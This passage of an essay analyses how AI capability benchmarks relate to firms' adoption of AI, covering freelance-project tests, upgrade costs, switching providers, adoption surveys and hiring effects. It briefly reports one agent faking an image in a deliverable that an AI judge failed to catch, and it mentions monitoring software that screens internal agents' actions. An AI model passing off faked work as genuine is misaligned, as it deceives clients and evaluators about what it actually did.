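*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and computer games. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Three human judges decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

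When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects, or 6 out of 240. Those were mostly small jobs, together worth 1.2 per cent of the total value. The most common faults across all the agents were poor quality, in 46 per cent of deliverables, and missing parts, in 36 per cent. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted an eight-minute one.

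AI models from around the same time succeeded at over 70 per cent of short written tasks, about half of GDPval's tasks and almost none of the freelance projects. The tests used different standards for success and left out different amounts of the work.

The freelance scores have since risen quickly. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, successive Anthropic models passed on these shares of the projects:

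| Model | Share of projects | Number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1 per cent, in July 2026. One release in this series added a single project and another added 18, so the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a poor guide to AI's progress over the next few months.

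Better models account for only part of the gains in the last two rows. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest tests gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize drafts. The budget also rose, from $30 a project to $50 for Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5.

The jump is also partly a result of counting only complete successes. Mazeika and colleagues also had judges compare the agents' work with one another's, and newer models were generally rated higher even though nearly all their work still failed. A drawing can improve from childish to almost professional without changing the pass rate. Once many projects are just below the standard that clients accept, another ordinary improvement pushes many of them over it.

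Even with a success rate of 15.8 per cent, trying AI on every project may not make sense for a client. By the running-cost rule, an attempt is worth making if it costs less than the success rate times the price of the human alternative. If Fable 5 used its whole $150 budget, the freelancer's price would have to be more than about $950 to justify the attempt, before counting the time to check the result. Many attempts cost less than $150, and a client who could tell in advance which projects suit AI would do much better.

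### Why the curves differ

Noise in the grading may help explain the flat curve in the workers' ratings, but noise of the size implied by GDPval can't explain most of the gap between that curve's slope and METR's. Mertens and colleagues think noise is unlikely to have biased their estimates much, but random mistakes in a yes-or-no judgment do flatten a curve, because they pull high and low success rates toward the middle. Two experts grading the same GDPval comparison agreed 71 per cent of the time. If both make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong about 18 per cent of the time. A true fall in the success rate from 90 to 10 per cent would then look like a fall from 76 to 24 per cent, which cuts the slope roughly in half. METR's slope is four times as steep as the slope in the workers' ratings for all models together, and about twelve times as steep for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

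Graders may also be systematically too generous. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing GPT-5.5 on 17.9 per cent of projects, while humans passed it on 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the underlying 3D model to notice. A worker grading a 700-word answer to an invented problem has nothing comparable to inspect, so can't find out whether the advice would have worked.

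Workers might also have misjudged how long the tasks take, which would make task length seem to matter less than it does. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope of 1.08, which they consider implausible.

Missing context seems a more serious problem. The example that a worker sees is about 150 words long and contains all the information needed. Much of a ten-hour task might consist of finding that information, such as by reading old files or asking colleagues, but the AI is given it. Long tasks therefore become more like short ones for the AI, while the worker still reports ten hours. GDPval also supplies the full context, and models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less of it.

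The choice of tasks probably matters most. METR's tasks are mostly technical problems in which one wrong step can ruin the result, and longer problems tend to have more steps. In many office tasks, extra length just means more of the same work, such as a longer report whose sections don't depend on one another. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope can be interpreted as a measure of how quickly the number of steps that must all go right grows with task length. They also checked whether METR's very short tasks caused the steep slope, but leaving those out only reduced it from 1.08 to 0.99.

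The freelance projects support this explanation. They come with the client's actual files, and the judges agreed with one another 94 per cent of the time, so noisy grading is much less of a concern. Yet the success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. AI can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it still can't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. No model had more than 38 successes, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that METR's steep curve is specific to software and similar technical work.

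### Smooth averages and sudden changes

Mertens and colleagues argue that a rising tide makes automation more gradual and gives people time to adapt. The average success rate does rise gradually in their data, but that doesn't guarantee that automation will be gradual.

Suppose the billing firm receives ten kinds of complaints in equal numbers, and AI settles 60 per cent of them correctly. It might succeed 60 per cent of the time with every kind, in which case someone has to check every reply. Or it might always succeed with six kinds and always fail with the other four. After testing it on those six, the firm could let it handle them unchecked. If a new model also masters a seventh kind, the average rises only from 60 to 70 per cent, but anyone who handles only that kind loses all their work at once.

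METR's results look more like the all-or-nothing case. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, every attempt had the same outcome for 83 per cent of model-task pairs. If the attempts were independent, each succeeding with the probability given by the baseline curve, the figure would be about 60 per cent. But METR repeats the same problem, whereas no two billing complaints are identical, so the firm's case is probably somewhere in between. The workers' ratings can't settle this, because they include at most two examples of each task.

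A flat curve can even make automation more sudden, because when a task's length makes little difference to AI's success rate, short and long tasks reach a firm's threshold for automation at nearly the same time. Suppose every firm automates a task once AI succeeds 90 per cent of the time. In the workers' ratings, the length of task that AI can do at any given success rate grows tenfold in nine months, so ten-hour tasks would reach 90 per cent nine months after one-hour tasks. With METR's seven-month doubling time, the gap would be almost two years.

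Automation should spread out over time because tasks need very different success rates. In the section on accuracy, the rate above which a firm could stop checking ranged from 75 per cent, where a mistake wastes two hours, to 99.7 per cent, where it wastes a hundred. If the odds of success double every two years, getting from 75 to 99.7 per cent takes about 14 years. The difference between legal work and installation work is equivalent to a little over two years. How gradually automation spreads may therefore depend more on how widely the time lost to mistakes varies than on how smoothly the models improve. Firms can also rearrange a whole workflow at once after a small improvement in AI, as in the chain model.

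### Projections for 2030

Mertens and colleagues project that, if progress continues at the pace they measured, by 2030 AI will do most of the tasks in their data to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time. The range is 85 to 96 per cent for work as good as an average worker's and 78 to 91 per cent for better work. They expect near-perfect success at the average worker's standard around 2035.

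The projections assume that the odds of success keep growing at the same rate and that the curve keeps its shape. Small changes in that shape matter most at the high success rates that the projections reach, although an alternative formula gave similar results. Mertens and colleagues call their figures an upper bound, because computing may become too expensive to keep scaling up and improvements in algorithms and hardware may slow.

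Their newest models date from August 2025, and progress since then makes that label doubtful. On the freelance projects, the best agent's odds of success grew about sevenfold in the nine months after October 2025, although larger budgets and better tools contributed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that staff at their research institute regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. AI had failed every task in a colleague's smaller trial, but in October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65 per cent. That score gives credit for partly finished work, so it isn't comparable with a success rate, but it accounts for the effort of gathering context, which the workers' examples leave out.

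Even if the projections are right, most checking could still be worthwhile in 2030. In the example where a missed failure wastes ten hours and a check takes fifteen minutes, the firm should keep checking until AI succeeds 97.2 per cent of the time, which is slightly above the top of the projected range.

### A success rate is not an adoption rate

Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the success rates don't mean firms can or should automate the same share of tasks today. The study covers only tasks that a language model might help with, supplies all the information needed, and ignores the cost of putting a system to work. The other tests are also limited to self-contained tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful as its scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rise, but argue that even high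 scores would not show that AI could do a whole profession. The Remote Labor Index leaves out any work that involves talking to the client, so it does not cover the complaints desk.

To break even, the small firm in the section on fixed costs would have had to save 88 per cent of the wages for the task. If checking the AI's work takes a quarter of the time the task would take, the firm can save at most 75 per cent, even if the AI never makes a mistake. Until checking becomes faster or installation cheaper, no improvement in the model's success rate would make the system worth buying.

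## Moving from one AI model to the next

A firm that already uses AI to handle complaints has paid to install it. A new model would replace an older AI model, and a saving of less than a cent per complaint can be enough to justify the switch.

### The cost of an upgrade

Software usually reaches a language model through an API, an interface for sending text to the provider's computers and getting an answer back. Each request includes the name of a model. A firm that moves to the provider's next model can often change that name and keep the rest of its software the same, including the connection to its billing records.

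Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured how much code people have to change when the model their application uses is retired. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved an application off a retiring OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, and matched 5,139 of them to an official announcement. Most applications (78 per cent) only sent prompts, and their median change added six lines. The median was 63 lines where the model used tools and 155 where it searched a collection of documents. It was nearly 700 where the owner had trained the model further, because that training doesn't carry over to a new model.

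Suppose the billing firm handles 250,000 complaints a year and a new model comes out every four months. The firm then handles about 83,000 complaints between one model and the next. If switching the model name and testing it on a few complaints costs $200, the upgrade pays for itself in that time by saving a quarter of a cent per complaint. The original $50,000 connection, spread over five years at 10 per cent, had to save 5.3 cents per complaint.

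### What a new model breaks

The $200 upgrade assumes that the firm trusts the new model. A model that is better on average can still fail at things the old one did well. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested this on models that judge whether search results are relevant. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7 per cent of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. Across the upgrades tested with the same prompt, this figure ranged from 2.3 to 22.6 per cent.

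Suppose the old model settles 90 per cent of complaints correctly and the new one 93 per cent, but the new one fails on the same 5.7 per cent of earlier successes. Of every 100 complaints, about eight that used to fail now succeed, and five that used to succeed now fail. If the firm has stopped checking the kinds of complaint that the old model always got right, some of those five errors will reach customers.

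The firm can run both models on the same complaints and have staff grade the replies. It would need about 1,150 complaints for an 80 per cent chance of confirming the 3-point gain. At three minutes a reply, the grading would cost about $2,500 in wages. The test is worthwhile because the gain saves representatives from handling 2,500 complaints over four months, which is worth about $9,000.

A 1-point gain is worth only $3,000, but confirming it would take about 8,800 complaints and cost $19,000. The firm could instead test only whether the new model is more than 2 points worse than the old one, as in a non-inferiority trial, which takes about 1,000 complaints. Small gains can therefore reach users cheaply only if firms are willing to adopt a new model without proof that it is better.

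A firm can also skip releases. If each release saves another cent per complaint and each upgrade costs $2,500, the firm does best by upgrading every second or third release. It still gets the small improvements, but later.

A new model can also disrupt automation by changing the form of its answers. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found that one new version did 3.9 percentage points worse at following instructions under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points worse under loose scoring. A person might not notice such a change, but a program that expects the refund amount on the first line might stop working. Models also vary from one run to the next. In tests that Xu and Wu cite, running each case once missed 42 per cent of the cases where the model's behavior had reliably changed.

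Prompts need work too, because people tune them to a particular model. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, note that testing a new model with the old prompt can make the model look worse than it is. But a firm upgrading its model can use the old model's output as a standard of acceptable quality, which it didn't have the first time. Practice also helps. Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, report that the software company Tursio first took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model. It now takes a couple of weeks, with a fixed set of tests to find which prompts need rewriting.

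### Upgrades that nobody chose

Providers also force upgrades by switching old models off. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and OpenAI at least six months for most models. Kim estimates that 82 per cent of the changes on GitHub came after the shutdown date. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was switched off. Fewer than one change in twenty mentioned any evaluation, so most of these users adopted the new model without measuring whether it was better.

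Many GitHub projects are probably hobbies, and 45 per cent of the genuine late changes were planned, with no mention of breakage. Firms with paying customers presumably take more care, but they face the same deadlines, which Casey and colleagues say come roughly every 12 months. A firm that would never have switched models for a 1-point improvement therefore gets a year's worth of improvements at once.

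### Moving to another company's model

Few people change provider when a model is retired, though that would be a natural time to do it. Kim found that, among the changes that named a replacement, only 8 per cent were moves to a different provider, while 16 per cent added a second provider alongside the first.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists what a customer has to leave behind or rebuild when switching models: conversation histories, connections to other software, access permissions, and tests written around one model's behavior. Contracts can matter more. A bank or hospital needs a supplier that documents how it handles data, keeps the data in the right country and accepts legal liability. It can't switch to a cheaper model from a company that can't promise this, however well the model scores on tests.

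A provider may also hold a cached copy of a long job in progress, and a new provider would have to process that job from the beginning. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) priced such a move between two Chinese models. The extra cost of moving came from losing the cache, since the new provider charged 44 to 47 per cent less than the old one when neither had a cached copy. Customers can avoid this cost by finishing open jobs on the old model.

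### Whether users stay with the first model that works

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) argue that users stay with the first model that is good enough for their work. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. They could see which model each customer used and when, but not the text of the requests. An automatic classifier sorted about 0.25 per cent of requests by subject.

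Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users by starting month and counted how many came back in later months. About 40 per cent of those who started on Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or on Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, substantially more than in later groups. For GPT-4o mini, only the group from its launch month stayed in large numbers. They call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. Customers try each new model on a problem that no earlier model could solve, and when one solves it, they build their systems around that model and stop looking for another.

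The data fit this explanation, but they also fit simpler ones. People who try a model in its first month may be heavier users who would have stayed with any good model, while those who arrive later have newer alternatives to move on to. Without the text, nobody can tell whether a customer's problem was previously unsolved. Even in the most loyal groups, 60 per cent had left by the fifth month.

Users can't stay with one model for long. Anthropic shut down Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026, so anyone still using it had to switch. Kim's results suggest that most such users move to the same company's next model, so being first may win the company customers long after it retires the model.

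Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found rapid turnover among models. The paper uses public usage and price data from OpenRouter, along with records of firms that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of its tokens that month, up from about 30 per cent in September. None of the ten had been released by February.

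### How buyers respond to price

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how much more customers buy when the price falls. Comparing prices across models would be misleading because better models tend to cost more, so the researchers used open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model has learned). Any company with suitable computers can run such a model, so several often sell the same one at different prices. When one of these sellers cut its price by 10 per cent, it sold about 11 per cent more tokens of that model.

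That is a small response, given that a customer could get the same model elsewhere. Part of it may not reflect customers' choices, since OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers. One explanation for the small response is that the sellers' versions differ. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that speed, reliability and limits on input length make each version a separate product. The estimate also comes from day-to-day price changes, so it may miss firms that take months to act on a lower price.

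Ordinary firms probably respond even less than customers of OpenRouter, which exists to make switching easy and disproportionately serves startups and app developers. Programming made up nearly half of its recent usage in the study. In Kim's sample, only 3 per cent of applications sent requests through software that makes models interchangeable. On Azure, whose customers are probably more established, about half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others used one model for more than 90 per cent of their work. But Azure offered few models from OpenAI's main competitors at the time, so its customers had fewer alternatives.

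The difference is clearest for open-weight models. Their share of all tokens on OpenRouter passed half in February 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：开发者转向中国开放模型，OpenAI和Anthropic面临分流压力* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Six months later, Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that most large companies were still only experimenting with them. The models were more popular in highly regulated industries, perhaps partly because firms can run them on their own computers.

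### The best model or the cheapest adequate one

Whether a better model is worth its price depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the best model costs $10 per task and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a cheaper one costs $1 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and checking costs the same for both. The better model prevents one failure in every ten tasks for an extra $9 per task, so it is worth buying if a failure costs more than $90. If a person can redo a failed task for $40, a firm should buy the cheaper model.

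Buyers tend to choose models of different ability for different tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models with an average score of 0.51 on an index of ability, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32. About 90% of all tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less, although the best scored above 0.7. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years, while flagship prices show no clear trend.

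Many of the cheap models are open-weight. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were 87 per cent cheaper than closed models with the same score. Only the developer and its partners can sell a closed model. How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post from spring 2026, estimated 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, so the gap on private tests is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work.

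A buyer of the best closed model is therefore paying for a lead of perhaps four to ten months. That is worth a lot to a firm with a task that no cheaper model can do. Once an open-weight model can do the task, the main reasons to pay extra are reliability, contracts and avoiding the trouble of moving. According to Taboga, the startup Lindy decided that these weren't worth several million dollars and moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

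However, open-weight models aren't always cheaper to run than closed ones. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, only two models scored higher on a widely used index. Running the index's tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $5,631 with Claude Fable 5, and $640 with Grok 4.5, a closed model that scored slightly lower than Kimi K3.

### New work or the old model's users

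Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 per cent in one week of January 2026 to 23 per cent in a week of July. Their weekly usage nearly tripled over that period, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, but total weekly usage grew by 50 trillion, and about five sixths of that growth went to other models. Much of the fall in share therefore came from new work going to other models, rather than existing work moving to them.

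Token counts also exaggerate the shift. If open-weight models cost a tenth as much per token, they could process half of all tokens and receive only 9 per cent of spending. Even so, 凤凰网科技 reports that Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek received 34 per cent of spending on programming models on OpenRouter in one week of November 2026, up from about 4 per cent a year earlier.

Demirer and colleagues looked at how usage of other models changed in the 20 days after a major release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost about the same. It replaced the older model's usage almost one for one and hardly affected other companies' models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, and total usage rose with it. Helped by a popular coding app that offered it free, Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week without noticeably reducing usage of its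 rivals.

These cases suggest that a better model at the same price mostly replaces the old one at first, while a much cheaper one brings in new work. The running-cost rule would predict this if a lower price made many more tasks worth automating and slightly better answers made only a few more so. But some of the work may have moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere, and free tokens attract uses that nobody would pay for. Twenty days is also too short to see the work that a more capable model makes possible, because someone has to notice the opportunity and build a system for it.

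The billing firm has to decide afresh whether to automate each new kind of work, such as insurance disputes. It can reuse its contract and some of its software, but it still has to connect the policy records, find out how often the model fails, and decide who checks the results. Putting a new model to work on insurance disputes could therefore take months, even if upgrading the complaints desk to the same model takes an afternoon.

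## How fast adoption has followed capability

A new model can do more of a firm's work from the day it comes out, but the firm may take months or years to use it for that work. Official surveys have now tracked adoption for about three years, but they count any firm that uses AI at all, even if it has not handed a task over to AI.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of them had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10 per cent, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That November the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 per cent, mostly because of the new wording. A chart of the Census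 data by the consultancy Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, shows a further rise from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent around the end of September 2026.

In the European Union, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20.0 per cent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's official data portal. The share rose by 6.5 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. It ranges from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5.2 per cent in Romania, though firms in both countries can buy the same models.

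We can compare these figures using the curve Griliches fitted to the spread of hybrid corn. If every firm could eventually adopt AI, the curve's slope is the yearly rise in the log-odds that a firm uses it.

| Firms | Period | Share using AI | Slope | Years from 12% to 88% at this slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, old question | Sept 2023 to late 2025 | 3.7% to 10% | 0.5 | 8 |
| US, new question | Nov 2025 to Sept 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.5 | 8 |
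| EU | 2021 to 2024 | 7.7% to 13.5% | 0.2 | 19 |
| EU | 2024 to 2025 | 13.5% to 20.0% | 0.5 | 8 |

If US firms keep adopting AI at this pace, half will be using it by the end of 2028 and 88 per cent by late 2032. But some firms may never find a use for it, just as some farmers never found hybrid corn worth planting.

A slope of 0.5 means the odds of a firm using AI double about every seventeen months. In the workers' ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, AI's odds of success took about two years to double, so by that comparison use has kept up with ability. On the freelance projects, the best agent's odds of success grew about sevenfold in nine months, so by that comparison use has fallen far behind. Neither comparison is very informative, because it is much easier for a firm to have a use for AI than for AI to finish a freelance project.

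Firms are fairly good at predicting their own adoption. Early in 2025, about 9 per cent planned to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9 per cent were, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate in early autumn was slightly above that range. This suggests that most firms follow existing plans to adopt AI rather than rushing to respond to each new model.

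Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. In Willison's chart, which averages six surveys, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees use it, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49. Fixed costs could explain part of this difference, but a large firm is also more likely to contain at least one user. If each employee independently had a 1 per cent chance of using AI, a firm of 30 would have a 26 per cent chance of containing a user, and a firm of 250 would have a 92 per cent chance. The real gap is much smaller, perhaps because whoever fills in the survey at a large firm doesn't know which employees use AI.

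### Trying a tool and handing over a task

The Census Bureau counts a billing firm as an AI user whether one representative asked a chatbot to reword an email last week or AI agents settle every complaint, though the second case involves far more automation.

Workers report more AI use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of individuals using generative AI for work at about 41 per cent in November 2025, when about 18 per cent of firms used AI. Part of the gap arises because firms that use AI employ more people on average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights each firm by its employment, which raises the figure for firms from 18 to 32 per cent.

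Even if every employee of the firms that report using AI used it, they would make up only 32 per cent of workers, so at least another 9 per cent would have to be using it at firms that report no use. The 9 per cent is a rough figure because the two surveys cover somewhat different populations, but it seems likely that many people have started using AI without any decision by their employer.

Other surveys give much higher figures for firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms actively use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. That figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a spending platform, who probably buy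 more software than the average business. The Census figure of about a quarter is a safer estimate for the whole economy.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

The best-known estimate of hours saved comes from a November 2024 survey of American workers by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Workers who used generative AI estimated that it saved them 5.4 per cent of their working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4 per cent. Today's agents can probably save more, but people are poor judges of their own time. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it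 had made them 19 per cent slower.

Firms also find it hard to turn saved time into lower costs. Suppose each of twenty representatives saves 2.2 hours a week. Together they save 44 hours, slightly more than one full-time job, but that time is spread across twenty people. To save a salary, the firm has to employ one fewer representative and give each of the others more complaints. If it doesn't, the representatives may answer more carefully or take longer breaks, and the firm's costs stay the same.

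The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 per cent reported no change, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease, according to Tabarrok. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6 per cent had reported no change. By firms' own account, therefore, the spread of AI had little visible effect on how many people they employed.

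### AI development as the fastest case

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives the March figure as 1 per cent. Reuters also reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the research, and that none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

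Going from 1 to 26 per cent in five months means the odds doubled about once a month. This isn't directly comparable with the Census figures, which measure the share of firms, not the share of work within one firm. Still, no ordinary firm seems to have reorganized that much work so quickly.

Even at Anthropic, use came after capability. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. AI succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later, in early 2026 at the latest. Around then, Claude was leading about 1 per cent of Anthropic's research. It probably took between five months and a bit over a year to go from passing the test to leading a quarter of the research. Reproducing a finished study is also much easier than deciding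 what to study next.

Several things made the handover unusually easy. The users are AI researchers who know the model's weaknesses and can build their own tools, so fitting AI to the work costs little. Much of the output can be tested quickly by running a program or checking whether a change raises a model's scores. A failed experiment wastes computing time but doesn't affect customers. AI researchers are also very well paid, so the running-cost rule allows more spending on computing and review.

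Anthropic also built expensive safeguards. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at a time in August, according to Reuters, and software screened every action before it happened. The software blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A company with that many agents can keep the cost of such a system low per agent, but a complaints desk could do so only by buying the system from someone else.

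The 26 per cent is uncertain because it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic published it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let the public follow what happens inside AI companies, but it also sells the model it is rating. AI judges can be far too generous. The Center for AI Safety found that its AI judge passed almost three times as many freelance projects as people did. If the bias stayed the same from month to month, the sharp rise would still be real.

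METR, an outside group, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can't check the result.

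If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. If Claude had done 26 per cent of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, the pace would have risen to only 1/0.74, or 1.35 times, that level. So most of the gain, if it is real, probably came from AI helping with work that people still led.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Anthropic, which has skilled users and quick tests, has therefore run into the same limit as the billing firm, though it has automated much more of its work. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

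### Customer service firms that changed course

The case of the payments company Klarna shows how hard it can be to tell whether a firm has really handed a task over to AI. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. By the company's account, the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and resolved customers' issues in under two minutes, down from eleven. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

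Klarna kept the assistant, which went on handling most of the chats. The company changed how it handled the rest, where customers wanted a person. That looks more like a correction to partial automation than a return to the old method, though many people took the change as proof that AI had failed at customer service.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself more completely. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. The following month the bank admitted that the jobs had not been redundant, apologized, and let the staff stay. The bank seems to have misjudged how much work the system had removed, a mistake a firm can make even when the system is good.

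Two cases can't show how common reversals are, especially since the press reports a company's apology to its staff but not its quiet decision to stop replacing representatives who leave. Broader figures from consultancies deserve caution. Gartner, for example, predicted in 2025 that half of the organizations expecting to cut their customer service workforce substantially would abandon those plans by 2027. Gartner sells advice to such organizations, and people have since repeated its forecast as if it were a count of firms that rehired.

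Both companies learned something they couldn't easily have learned by testing the model. Klarna already knew how many chats its assistant could finish, but not how customers would feel about having no alternative. A small pilot would have shown part of this, but the effects on repeat calls and the hardest complaints may appear only when the system handles most of the work.

### Young workers and hiring

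Firms can also hand tasks to AI without dismissing anyone and hire fewer people instead. Surveys that ask about AI's effect on employment may miss this, but payroll records can help detect it.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent. Employment in the highest-ranked fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

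Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (0.89 against 1.10 times its original level). That gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

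Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. We would expect this, because AI needs a smaller advantage to replace someone who is leaving than someone who is staying. A small advantage could therefore reduce hiring for years before it led to any layoffs.

A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, shows the same pattern in customer service, where employment of young representatives fell while employment of older ones stayed fairly stable or grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has, than at knowledge that comes from experience.

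AI may not be the cause of these declines, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Rising interest rates also slowed hiring in these years, although the gap has continued to widen long after rates peaked. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The most persuasive evidence that AI is the cause is that the declines occur mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work.

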